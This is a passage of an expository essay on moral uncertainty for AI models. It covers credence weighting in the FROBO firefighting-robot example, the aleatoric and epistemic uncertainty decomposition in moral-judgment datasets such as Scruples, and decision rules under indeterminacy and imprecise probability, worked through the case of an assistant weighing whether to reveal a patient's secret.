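Szabo and Modgil give the example of FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The left room holds insulin that many diabetics may need if the blockade continues, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. FROBO can save only one room. Sixty percent of people favour judging its actions by utilitarianism, and 40 percent by a rule that it must help anyone in immediate danger. They score saving the left room 1 and the right room 0 under utilitarianism, and the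 left room 0 and the right room 3 under the rule.

FROBO has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the left room. One of their methods multiplies the 0.6 by a reliability factor of 0.1 and rescales the credences to add up to 1:

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4) = 0.13.

A second method gives 0.2. For the right room, where the consequences are clear, the credence stays at 0.6. With the second method, the left room has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room has 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO rescues the patient.

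It makes sense for FROBO to distrust its forecast. The adjusted numbers are weights for how far to rely on a theory when judging a particular option. They are no longer shares, because 60 percent of people still favour utilitarianism. They also aren't credences that utilitarianism is true, because that claim can't be 13 percent likely when FROBO considers one option and 60 percent likely when it considers the other. A utilitarian would account for the doubt by lowering the expected benefit of saving the insulin, without becoming any less utilitarian.

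Because FROBO uses separate weights for each option, it can rank one room higher even when every theory ranks the other higher, as Szabo and Modgil prove in general. Suppose one form of utilitarianism scores the left and right rooms 1 and 0, and another scores them 4 and 3. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the left room gets 2.2 and the right room gets 2.61. With any single set of weights, the left room would win by 1 point. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and take it as a sign that aggregation methods need to account for context. One would also expect such reversals from weights that aren't credences in the theories.

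Shares can still be good weights for another reason. Steingrüber and Baum argue that when nobody can show which norms are correct, democratic methods try to provide a political justification instead of a theoretical one. People affected by an AI system may be entitled to a say in how it behaves, in proportion to their numbers, even if many of them are wrong. A developer who reasons this way is counting votes, so they shouldn't describe the result as the probability that an action is right.

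### When disagreement should move a credence

Other people's opinions can still be evidence about morality. Steingrüber and Baum regard moral uncertainty as the rational response to disagreement among reasonable people and among developed moral theories. If the assistant is 95 percent sure that telling the daughter is right, it should probably become less sure if it learns that half of the most thoughtful nurses and ethicists disagree after studying the same facts.

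How much the assistant should change its view depends on what the disagreement is about. Suppose the objectors think the daughter would bully her father, but the assistant has known her for years and is sure she wouldn't. Their objection is then about a fact, so it gives the assistant no reason to change its mind about whether a man's health outweighs his wish for secrecy.

It also depends on how people would have answered if the claim were false. Suppose people tend to sympathise with worried daughters, so each person approves of telling her with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.6 if it is wrong. The assistant starts at 0.5 and asks ten people, whose answers are independent given the moral facts. Seven approve. The likelihood of seven approvals and three objections is proportional to 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ = 0.00048 if telling her is right, and to 0.6⁷ × 0.4³ = 0.00179 if it is wrong. The assistant's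 credence should fall to about 0.21. In this case, seventy percent approval is evidence *against* telling her, because the assistant would have expected more approval if telling her were right.

So a share can raise a credence, lower it or leave it unchanged, and the assistant needs a view about people's moral reliability to tell which. Nobody can measure that reliability without already knowing some moral answers. Steingrüber and Baum add that arguments from the wisdom of crowds depend on there being an objective fact for the crowd to be right about. Someone who turned to the crowd because she doubted that such facts exist can't simply assume one.

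### Who could mark the answer?

Whether this reading of the 0.7 passes the first test depends on which account of morality is correct, and the assistant can't be certain of that either. It can give a probability to realism, and then a probability that telling her is right if realism is true. Because the second probability is conditional, it is about something definite even if realism is false.

If moral realism is true, there is also a good argument that the numbers should obey the rules of probability, except the rule that necessary truths get probability 1, which nobody with an ordinary mind can follow. The argument, which is about distance from the truth, requires that there be a moral truth, but not that anyone know it. Non-cognitivists can make the same argument if they adopt a minimal account of truth, on which calling a moral claim true is just another way of making it. But then anyone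 who judges that the assistant's 0.7 was close to the truth is expressing her own approval of telling the daughter.

Moral credences meet one part of the third test much better than the other. Many things can change them, including a new argument, an overlooked consequence, an inconsistency with another judgment, or the discovery that thoughtful people disagree. But there is no outcome to check them against. A year from now, people will still disagree about whether the assistant should have told the man's daughter, even though everyone will know whether he had a stroke.

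A panel of ethicists could provide an answer key, but the assistant's score would then measure how well it predicts the panel. The considered opinion of people 200 years from now might be a better key, if moral opinion improves. But we can only tell whether it has improved by relying on our own moral views. An adviser in a slave society who assigned a low probability to the claim that slavery is wrong would have scored well by his contemporaries' opinions but terribly by ours, and we prefer the second score because we think slavery is wrong.

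Some moral claims are certain enough to test an assistant's probabilities against. An assistant that gave "torturing someone for fun is wrong" a probability of only 0.7 would be badly underconfident, and developers could compile thousands of similar claims. But good results on them would be little evidence that the assistant is well calibrated on cases like the man's secret, because a model's calibration on easy claims can differ from its calibration on hard ones.

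## Can the sources be told apart in data?

Waiting a year won't show whether a moral opinion is correct, but a developer can collect moral judgments in large numbers. With enough of them, the developer might hope to learn where the 0.7 comes from.

Machine-learning researchers divide a prediction's uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the names to the Latin for dice and the Greek for knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), lists safety requirements among the reasons for distinguishing the two.

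### Two assistants that both report 0.7

Suppose two assistants each give a probability of 0.7 that the next person they ask will approve of telling the daughter. The survey assistant has the results of a very large poll and is sure that exactly 70 percent of people approve. The village assistant works in a village where everyone agrees about family matters, but it doesn't know whether they approve in this case. It gives a probability of 0.7 that everyone approves and 0.3 that nobody does.

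Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. Both assistants' predictions have an entropy of H(0.7), or about 0.88 bits. The usual split is

total entropy = average entropy if we knew which hypothesis was right + information still to be gained about which hypothesis is right.

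Researchers call the average entropy aleatoric. The other term is the mutual information between the answer and the hypothesis, and they call it epistemic.

| | Survey assistant | Village assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.88 bits | 0.88 bits |
| Aleatoric part | 0.88 bits | 0 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.88 bits |

The survey assistant has only one hypothesis, so it has no others to rule out. The village assistant has two, and either one would make the next answer certain. If the next person approves, the survey assistant's probability stays at 0.7 and the village assistant's rises to 1.

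Most real predictors would fall between these extremes. An assistant that assigns equal probability to the share being 90 or 50 percent also reports 0.7, but its uncertainty is about 0.73 bits aleatoric and 0.15 bits epistemic. One approval raises its reported probability to 0.76.

Researchers don't agree that the mutual information measures ignorance. By this measure, an assistant that has no information about the share, and considers every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, has only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If it then learned that people are unanimous, and gave even odds to "everyone" and "nobody", its epistemic uncertainty would rise to 1 bit, although it had ruled out nearly every possibility. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a case like this to show how far definitions conflict. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among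 the remaining hypotheses consider it maximal here, while those who define it by how many hypotheses remain consider it close to zero.

### Scruples

*SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) was an early paper to apply the distinction to moral judgments. Its dataset contains 32,766 real-life anecdotes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 626,714 verdicts from other users. In one anecdote, the writer tells an insurance salesman "Sorry, not interested" and shuts the door before he can speak. All seven voters sided with the writer, but many other anecdotes divided people.

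An ordinary classifier gives each verdict a single probability. Lourie and colleagues point out that a 0.5 could mean either an even chance that everybody picks that verdict or certainty that half of people pick it. They changed the last layer of the network to separate the two. An ordinary network gives verdict *j* a score zⱼ and converts the scores into probabilities. Theirs sets αⱼ = e^zⱼ and uses the α values to define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all the ways the voters might divide. The expected share for verdict *j* is αⱼ divided by the sum of the α values, which equals the probability an ordinary classifier would give. A larger sum means less uncertainty about the shares.

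With only two verdicts, approve and disapprove, three very different models can all expect a share of 0.7:

| α for approve and disapprove | Standard deviation of the share | Expected share after one approval |
|---|---|---|
| 700 and 300 | 0.014 | 0.70 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 0.07 and 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

The model with 700 and 300 is close to the survey assistant, and the model with 0.07 and 0.03 is close to the village assistant.

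Training adjusts the α values to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which can separate the three models only if several people judge the same story. With one vote per story, the probability of the data depends only on the expected share, so all three models fit equally well. With two votes per story, their fits differ because the chance that both voters approve is 0.49 with α values of 700 and 300, 0.51 with 7 and 3, and 0.68 with 0.07 and 0.03. Half of the stories in the collection had at least eight votes.

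The new layer helped a little. Lourie and colleagues scored their models by cross-entropy, which is lower when the predicted shares fit the votes better. On the anecdotes, their best language model scored 1.030 with the layer and 1.046 without it. They estimated that a forecaster who knew every true share would still score about 0.742, because individual votes vary.

But the improvement probably came from keeping the minority's votes, not from separating controversy from ignorance. When they trained an ordinary classifier on the vote shares instead of the majority's verdict, it did just as well as the Dirichlet version. Their scores also measured only how good the predicted shares were, not whether the model was unsure of them when it should have been. The language models they used are tiny by current standards, and a modern one would presumably predict the shares far better. But even a modern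 system that reports a single 0.5 still has the ambiguity they identified.

### A million answers about nurses

In a widely cited 2017 definition, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can explain away. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition conflicts with the mutual-information measure.

Young's abstract counterexample can be illustrated with secrets. Suppose all of an assistant's training data concern secrets that patients told to nurses, and people are evenly split on whether these should be passed on. Nobody has asked them about secrets told to machines. People all agree about those, but they are equally likely to be all for passing them on or all against it, and their answers about nurses don't help predict which.

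The assistant's uncertainty about the machine case is 1 bit, all of it mutual information, so it counts as epistemic under the measure. But a million more answers about nurses would leave it at 1 bit, so it doesn't count as epistemic under the definition. It can't be aleatoric either, because a person who knew which way everyone leaned would have no uncertainty. A single answer about a machine would remove the whole bit.

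Young concludes that there are three kinds of uncertainty rather than two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. A developer who sees a single figure for epistemic uncertainty can't tell whether to collect more data or different data. If a small fraction of the training data concerns machines, more of the same data will eventually help, but the amount needed is inversely proportional to that fraction.

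New information can even create epistemic uncertainty. If two people each toss a coin in private, seeing one coin doesn't help you predict the other. If someone then truthfully announces that the coins match, you still don't know how either one landed, but seeing one would now tell you how the other landed. The mutual information between them has risen from 0 to 1 bit.

Developers usually can't calculate the mutual information for a large network, so they often train an ensemble, which is several copies started from different random points, and measure how much the copies disagree. Young tested this on a noisier version of the example, in which the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.53 bits throughout. The disagreement among eight small networks fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end, because they had all learned the same hedged answer. That answer is perfectly calibrated,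 so a calibration test wouldn't reveal that the ensemble had missed nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty.

The opposite error is also possible. For linear models with more adjustable parameters than training examples, Young proves that the disagreement depends on how widely the developer scattered the starting values, which is unrelated to how much anyone knows.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

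An ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates should often vary independently if they measure separate things. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared many methods for producing these estimates in image recognition. Kirchhof and colleagues report rank correlations between the two of 0.8 to 0.999, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images identically. The two kinds of estimate were also about equally good at predicting disagreement among human labellers and at detecting unfamiliar images.

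Some of this correlation may come from the images themselves, since a blurry picture can be both ambiguous and unfamiliar. In the benchmark, replacing the aleatoric estimates with true values left correlations of up to 0.45, still far below 0.999.

Part of the problem is that a small ensemble can't produce certain combinations of the two figures, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose a developer wants five models to represent the village assistant. If every model is certain, their average can be 0.6 or 0.8 but not 0.7. The closest the developer can get is three models certain of approval, one certain of disapproval and one at 0.5. The average is then 0.7, but 0.2 of the 0.88 bits count as aleatoric, although the village assistant has no aleatoric uncertainty. Ten models could represent it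 exactly, with seven certain of approval and three certain of disapproval. An ensemble of N models has this problem only when the aleatoric part is below 1/N bits, so larger ensembles are less affected.

The problem is worse for larger models, because they tend to make more confident predictions and so have lower estimates of aleatoric uncertainty. In Christensen and colleagues' experiments, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20 percent for the largest networks.

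Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, found a different weakness. They trained five models to recognise animals and vehicles, then mixed photographs of house numbers into the test images. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the familiar pictures. Aldomà and colleagues think developers should model a third source, domain uncertainty, which is uncertainty about whether an input is the kind of thing the system learned from. This would be useful for a secret told to a machine, because five models that had all learned from secrets between people might all give the same confident but wrong answer.

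*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compared estimates from several methods for separating sources of uncertainty with known true values. Two methods that use Gaussian processes came closest. Most of the others missed the models' systematic errors.

### Reducible by what?

Yusuf Sale and colleagues defend the split, as reported in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026). They consider the distinction sound as long as people say what is allowed to change. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one setting and epistemic in another, and they attribute the failures to particular formulas.

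For example, if you can only keep rolling a fair die, your uncertainty about the next roll will never shrink. But *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) points out that if you could measure everything that affects how the die lands, the roll would become predictable and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. *JUCAL* (2026) likewise notes that measuring extra features can reduce uncertainty that people describe as irreducible.

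The survey assistant can do this too. Suppose its 70 percent comes from the earlier three-to-one mixture of adult children (80 percent approval) and elderly patients (40 percent). Knowing which group the next person belongs to lowers its average entropy from 0.88 bits to 0.75 × H(0.8) + 0.25 × H(0.4), or about 0.78 bits. Asking more people the same single question would not produce this reduction.

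Alamri and colleagues accept the defence, but want researchers to name the resource that would reduce the uncertainty, such as more data, more computing power or a more flexible model. In one experiment, they trained models to separate two kinds of points divided by a curved boundary. A model that could draw only straight boundaries stayed too uncertain however much data it had. A developer could easily have mistaken this excess uncertainty for noise in the data, but a sufficiently flexible network removed it. When they trained a flexible network on few examples, it was overconfident. More data made it more uncertain but brought it closer to the truth, so lower uncertainty isn't always an improvement.

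The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty shifts especially easily in conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues observe that a chatbot's uncertainty about what a user means is irreducible if the chatbot must answer straight away, but reducible if it can ask a question. They would rather study how systems handle such missing information than keep refining separate estimates of the two kinds. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) would replace the two categories with measures tied to a particular decision. It also warns that mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would eventually remove, and can be badly off.

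The defence answers Young's contradiction, and Young agrees that it disappears once "reducible" means reducible by some stated source of data. But the developer then has to know which resource to name. For moral judgments, the useful resource is often a different question, which neither more votes nor a bigger model will supply.

### Three hundred objections

Suppose the survey assistant is right about the poll, and 700 of 1,000 adults approve of telling the daughter. The 300 objections could have very different causes:

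- Everyone pictures the same case and cares about the same things, but it is a borderline case of "acceptable". People who have to answer yes or no come down on different sides.
- The objectors misread the question. They thought the assistant was going to tell the man's neighbours.
- The objectors assumed different facts. They imagined a daughter who would bully her father about his pills.
- The objectors understood the case and assumed the same facts as everyone else, but they think keeping a secret matters more than preventing a stroke.

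Each of these produces 700 approvals and 300 objections. The entropy split counts all 0.88 bits as aleatoric every time, as if people's moral opinions were rolls of a die. No cleverer analysis of the votes would help, because the votes are identical. (Inferring what the man wants from his choices alone runs into a similar problem.)

The causes do predict different answers to *other* questions:

| Cause of the objections | Ask the same person again in new words | State the missing fact | Ask for reasons | Offer "borderline" |
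|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Some switch sides | Little change | Both sides mention the same considerations | Many choose it |
| Misreading | Many switch to approval | Little change, unless it exposes the mistake | The reasons don't fit the case | Little change |
| Different assumed facts | Firm answers | Many switch to approval | Objectors mention the bullying | Little change |
| Different values | Firm answers | Little change | Objectors mention the secret | Little change |

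Asking people again is the easiest of these, and studies of moral choices already use it to separate disagreement between people from each person's own indecision. It can't distinguish a clash of values from a clash of assumptions, since both produce stable answers. It can also mislead, because someone who skims the same text twice may misread it the same way, and someone who has called a borderline case acceptable may repeat the answer just to be consistent. Rewording the text helps with skimming, and a simple question such as "Who would the assistant tell?" catches misreading more directly.

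Stating the missing fact works best as an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign half of the 300 objectors to reread the case with an added sentence saying that the daughter has always respected her father's decisions, and the other half to reread the original. If 60 percent of the first group now approve, compared with 10 percent of the second, the added sentence changed the minds of about half the objectors who read it. Roughly 15 of the original 30 percentage points then depended on assumptions about the daughter. The people who approved should be tested the same way, because some may have assumed that she was kinder than she is. The added sentence might also work by making readers fond of her, so a careful study would include a group who read something equally warm but irrelevant.

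Researchers first have to guess which fact is missing. Language models may be able to help. Some methods described in *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) have a model write several clarified versions of a question, then measure how much its answers vary. Large variation suggests that some unstated detail matters, though people's answers might not vary in the same way. Researchers can also ask people whether they need more information. The forum behind Scruples gave users that option, and they chose it in about 2 percent of verdicts. That figure probably understates the problem, because people who fill in a missing fact without noticing don't know that anything is missing.

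The reasons people give for their judgments can reveal assumptions that no researcher thought of, but people sometimes invent reasons after the fact, and explaining a judgment can change it. These reasons are therefore better used to suggest hypotheses for experiments than as proof. Asking people who approve of an action is also useful, since they may agree for incompatible reasons.

A "borderline" option shows how much of a split came from forcing people to choose. Suppose 500 people now call the disclosure acceptable, 150 call it unacceptable and 350 call it borderline. If everyone else kept their original answer, 200 of those 350 had approved and 150 had objected, so half of the original 300 objections came from people who had no firm objection. The survey should offer "I don't know" and "I need more information" separately, or people who are missing a fact will choose "borderline" too.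 Even then, the answers show only that people find the case borderline, which epistemicists could accept while still thinking that the word has a hidden boundary.

### Labels that fit either moral truth

If people still disagree after these measurements have removed every misreading, false assumption and borderline answer, they disagree about values, and more labels won't show who is right.

Suppose Mara and Tom each build a model of how people's opinions relate to the moral truth. Mara thinks people are fairly reliable, so she expects 70 percent to approve of telling the daughter if it is right and 40 percent if it is wrong. Tom thinks sympathy for worried daughters misleads people in this kind of case, so he expects 40 percent to approve if it is right and 70 percent if it is wrong. Both start with even odds that telling her is right. They then survey a million people, and 70 percent approve.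 Mara becomes practically certain that telling her is right, and Tom that it is wrong.

The survey fits both models perfectly, and no survey of this kind could favour one over the other, because Mara and Tom would have given the same probability to every possible result. Labels can refute some theories of moral reliability. If Mara had expected 90 percent approval for right acts and 60 percent for wrong ones, a result of 70 percent from a million people would have shown that she was mistaken about something. But if a theory fits the labels, so does the same theory with "right" and "wrong" exchanged.

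Most people would find Tom's model strange as a general account of human judgment. It is less strange for a single question on which a whole society might share a bias, since majorities have been badly wrong before. Testing people on easy moral questions wouldn't settle whether the model is right about such a question, just as testing an assistant on easy questions wouldn't show that it is well calibrated on hard ones.

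By the mutual-information measure, an assistant's doubt between Mara's conclusion and Tom's is epistemic, like its doubt about secrets told to machines. But the assistant could get a different kind of data about secrets by asking one person about a machine. Nobody knows of a source of moral verdicts that doesn't depend on somebody's judgment. Lourie and colleagues avoided this problem by building a model that instead predicts what a community will think of an action. They warn that one community's norms may be inappropriate for another.

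## Why does the source of the number matter for what an AI should do?

An assistant needs only a probability and the stakes to calculate an expected value, so a developer who can't tell where the 0.7 comes from might hope that the source makes no difference. With the same stakes as in the sealed-coin case (+10 if telling the daughter matches the relevant values, −20 if it doesn't, and 0 for silence), telling her is worth +1 at 0.7, slightly more than silence. At any probability below two-thirds, silence would be the better choice.

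But besides speaking or keeping quiet, the assistant can ask the man, wait, or refer the question to someone else. How useful these other options are depends on what the 0.7 refers to.

### What it is worth to ask

Suppose the 0.7 is a credence that the man would endorse the disclosure, and that his answer would settle the matter. There is then a 0.7 probability that he says yes, in which case the assistant tells his daughter and gains 10. If he says no, it keeps quiet and gets 0. The expected value of asking first is therefore 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Acting without asking is worth 1, so asking is worth up to 6.

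Those 6 points come entirely from the cases where telling her would have been a mistake. With 100 patients like him, an assistant that told every daughter would do 700 points of good and 600 points of harm. An assistant that asked first would do the same good without the harm.

Asking may upset him, and waiting a week leaves him at risk. But if his chance of a stroke is 4 percent a year, it is less than 0.1 percent in any one week.

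He may also give an answer that he would reject after thinking it over. If his answer has a 90 percent chance of matching his considered view, a yes raises the probability from 0.7 to about 0.95 and a no lowers it to about 0.21. Asking is then worth up to 4.7. At 60 percent reliability it is worth 0.8, and at 52 percent it is worth nothing, because the assistant would tell the daughter regardless of his answer. An assistant that expects to learn nothing from him is in the same position as one guessing about the coin in the sealed box.

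### Seventy winners and thirty losers

Now suppose the 0.7 is a known share of patients. The company that runs the assistant has to choose one rule for 100 patients who have stopped taking their pills. It knows that 70 of them would each gain 10 points if the assistant told their families, and that 30 would each lose 20. A second survey would be worth nothing because it would return 70 percent again. But finding out *which* 30 patients would lose is worth 6 points per patient, though the company would have to ask each patient and drop the single rule.

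If the company keeps the single rule, telling the families has an average value of +1 per patient. The arithmetic is the same as before, but the company already knows how many people will gain and lose, so the +1 is no longer a prediction under uncertainty. The company has to decide whether 700 points of benefit to some people justify 600 points of harm to others.

The economist John Harsanyi defended averaging. He argued that an impartial person should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected, and from that position telling the families is a gamble worth +1. The philosopher John Rawls objected that this treats separate people as if they were one person. One person can sensibly accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow, but the 30 patients who lose never receive the gains. A company that gave losses just 17 percent more weight than gains would choose not to tell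 the families, and no survey could show that this was a mistake.

The difference between predicting and choosing is harder to see when an assistant handles patients one at a time. It may know only that each new patient belongs to a group in which 70 percent would gain, so +1 is a reasonable forecast for him. But if it treats 100 patients this way, the company can foresee that about 30 of them will lose. The company also can't tell those 30 that the gamble was in their own interest, because many of them knew they wanted silence and nobody asked them.

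### The promise to Mary

Asking is less useful when the doubt concerns a borderline case. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) adapts an example from Michael Smith and Frank Jackson. You may have promised to vote for Mary while at a party, and you have since learned that Fred's policies are much better. In the original example, you can't quite remember what happened. Williams changes it so that you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were on the borderline between sober enough to make a promise and too drunk to make one.

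The assistant is in much the same position. Suppose that telling the daughter is worth +10 if "I understand" was not a promise and −20 if it was, and that it was not a promise on 70 percent of the acceptable sharpenings. If the assistant asks the man whether it promised, he will give his opinion about a conversation they both remember. The assistant would do better to ask him to release it from any promise, because if he agrees, telling her breaks no promise on any sharpening.

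If he won't discuss it, the assistant still has to decide. The simplest option in Williams's survey is to treat the borderline case as ordinary uncertainty, which gives +1 again. This suits epistemicists, who think there is a hidden fact about whether the assistant promised. Williams points out that it seems strange for anyone else, because someone who is ordinarily uncertain can gather evidence or hope for one answer, and neither makes much sense for someone who knows there is no answer.

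Epistemicists must still decide whether doubt about how a vague moral term applies is doubt about a fact or about morality. The distinction matters if, as Williams thinks, uncertainty about morality should play no part in expected value calculations. Suppose an action has a value of 1 if a vague moral term applies to its outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and you think the two equally likely. If your doubt is about a fact, the action has an expected value of 0.5, and you should prefer an alternative worth 0.8. If your doubt is about morality, the action is worth either 1 or 0, and you can't know whether the alternative is better. Williams leans towards treating doubts about vague terms as factual but knows of no compelling argument either way.

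### The bowerbird's arithmetic

The next group of options changes the theory of truth. Williams imagines a bowerbird that values a situation by the number of blue things in it. The bird can peck right to create one blue object, or left to create two borderline blue ones. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, it isn't true that the two objects are blue, so they count for nothing and the bird should peck right. If borderline claims are both true and false, it is true that the objects are blue, so they count as two and the bird should peck left. If truth comes in degrees and each object is blue to degree 0.6, they count as 1.2 and the bird should peck left, but at degree 0.4 they count as 0.8 and it should peck right.

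The assistant's decision changes in the same way. Suppose its rule is never to make it true that it has broken a promise. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, it may tell the daughter. If they are both true and false, it must keep quiet. If truth comes in degrees, it could weight the outcomes by 0.7 and 0.3 and arrive at +1, the same figure an epistemicist would get, though it would not be estimating anything.

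This approach doesn't cover every case, because what someone ought to do overall can also be indeterminate. For such cases, Williams thinks the best non-classical rule is to choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree. Here, telling her is permissible to degree 0.7 and silence to degree 0.3, so the assistant should tell her. Choosing clearly permissible actions over borderline ones is sensible, but the rule doesn't account for the size of the stakes. The result would be the same if breaking a promise were worth −2,000. Williams notes that the corresponding rule for ordinary uncertainty is known to fail in cases like Jackson's, where a doctor should prescribe the safe drug even though it is certain not to be the best.

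### Making up one's mind

Williams proposes that someone in a borderline case has to make a judgment call. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014), a man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, and a person called Omega will come out. The machine will change Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him an investment that costs $100 now and pays Omega thousands.

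| | Omega is Alpha | Omega is not Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine simply gave Alpha a 50 percent chance of survival, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. Williams thinks that when it is indeterminate whether Alpha survives, he shouldn't average the columns. He may instead take any action that is best on at least one sharpening, a rule known as Caprice. Investing and rejecting both qualify. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, which requires Alpha to choose arbitrarily between them, with chances that match the proportions of sharpenings.

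These rules don't allow for compromise. Suppose the assistant could give the daughter a hint by suggesting, without mentioning the pills, that she take her father for a check-up. The hint is worth +6 if the assistant made no promise and −5 if it did.

| | No promise | Promise | Expected value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her | +10 | −20 | +1.0 |
| Hint | +6 | −5 | +2.7 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

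An assistant that treats the case as ordinary uncertainty will give her a hint. Caprice does not allow this, because telling her is best if the assistant made no promise and silence is best if it did. Williams accepts the same result for a patient on the border between life and death. Doctors may give the patient the expensive treatment or none at all, but not a cheap and mediocre one. Many people will see this as a reason to reject the theory, since a hint seems a sensible response to a half-promise. They need a different account of what the two columns represent, because the hint is not the best option in either column.

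Judgment calls also have to fit together over time. Suppose that on Monday the assistant decides it made no promise and asks the daughter to travel to the house, which makes the outcome worse by 1. On Tuesday it decides that it did promise, and cancels the visit. Each decision was best on some sharpening, but the result is −1, which is worse than silence on every sharpening. Williams therefore holds that someone who makes up her mind must stick to it. On this view, when she decides that her words were no promise, she comes to believe it and resolves to treat such words the same way in future.

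The philosopher Sarah Moss rejects this requirement. She thinks that what a person can rationally do depends only on that person's state of mind at the time. If someone still believes on Tuesday that she made no promise, she should act on that belief then, but if she has changed her mind, she isn't bound by Monday's decision. The cancelled visit was a waste, but people who change their minds often waste effort without being irrational at any point.

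The advantage of Moss's view is that nobody has to obey a past choice they admit was arbitrary. Its disadvantage is that a person can lose out for certain through a series of choices that were each acceptable. If Williams is right, developers should give the assistant a record of its earlier judgment calls, because an assistant that forgets each conversation can't keep to them.

### The same choice in a million homes

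An arbitrary choice is easier to accept from one voter than from a system that talks to a million patients. Williams defends arbitrary choice on the grounds that a neutral critic can't object to the result. Anyone who says the assistant should have kept quiet is assuming that "I understand" was a promise, but whether it was one is indeterminate.

That defence applies to each verdict but not to the pattern they form. If a million copies of the assistant each chose at random in the way Williams describes, about 700,000 would tell a family member and 300,000 would keep quiet. Two neighbours who had said the same words and received the same answer could get opposite treatment. A critic can object to this without taking a position on what a promise is. If the developer instead makes one arbitrary choice for everyone, the neighbours get equal treatment, but one company has decided a million cases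 arbitrarily.

Williams also distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to let a coin decide, which his theory forbids. If the assistant made no promise, flipping a coin between telling her and staying silent is worth 5, less than telling her. If it did promise, the flip is worth −10, less than staying silent. A person can perhaps pick an option arbitrarily and then endorse it as their own judgment. It is unclear whether a language model can do this, because its arbitrary choices may come from a random number generator, which is hard to distinguish from a coin.

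Unlike the voter at the party, a developer that expects a million similar conversations can usually avoid making an arbitrary call. Williams thinks that such calls should make us uneasy, because the process that led to one verdict could as easily have led to its opposite, and that moral agents avoid them where they can. The developer can train the assistant to answer requests for secrecy with "I can't promise that" or "I won't tell anyone unless your life is in danger," and it can publish the rule so that patients know what to expect. It still has to choose the rule, but it can give reasons for the choice, consult patients and change the rule later. This would not settle what the assistant owes to the man it has already answered.

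### A range in place of a number

Some philosophers think the assistant shouldn't have any single credence when its evidence is thin. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to defend any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, discusses an urn of 100 balls, of which 30 are black and the rest are red or blue in unknown proportions. Your credence that a random ball is black should be 0.3. The evidence rules out only proportions of blue above 0.7, and some philosophers conclude that your credence that the ball is blue should be the whole range from 0 to 0.7.

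An imprecise probability is a set of ordinary probability functions. The standard way to learn from evidence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, is to update each function separately. Suppose the assistant's starting probability that the man puts health first ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. With β = 0.85, his tick on the clinic's form moves the range to between 0.37 and 0.90. After five such choices, it would run from about 0.95 to just under 1. The range shows how much the answer still depends on the assistant's starting probability, which a single figure of 0.7 doesn't show.

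An assistant with a range of probabilities can't just maximise expected value, because an action's expected value depends on which probability in the range is used. Under one common rule, maximality, the assistant prefers one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. It may choose any action as long as it doesn't prefer another one to it. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a post on a discussion forum, presents maximality as a natural extension of the usual theory.

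Suppose the assistant's credence that the man would endorse the disclosure runs from 0.4 to 0.9. Telling his daughter is worth between −8 and +7, and silence is worth 0, so the assistant prefers neither and may do either. But if the man's answer would settle the matter, asking him is worth between 4 and 9. For every probability in the range, asking beats silence by at least 4 points and telling her by at least 2. As long as the burden of asking is less than 2 points, maximality requires the assistant to ask. So the assistant can have a clear best option even with a range this wide, if it has a way to learn more.

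### Turning down five dollars

Elga's objection is that no good rule connects ranges to choices. Suppose you care only about money and your probability of rain runs from 10 to 80 percent. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and you know in advance that both are coming:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
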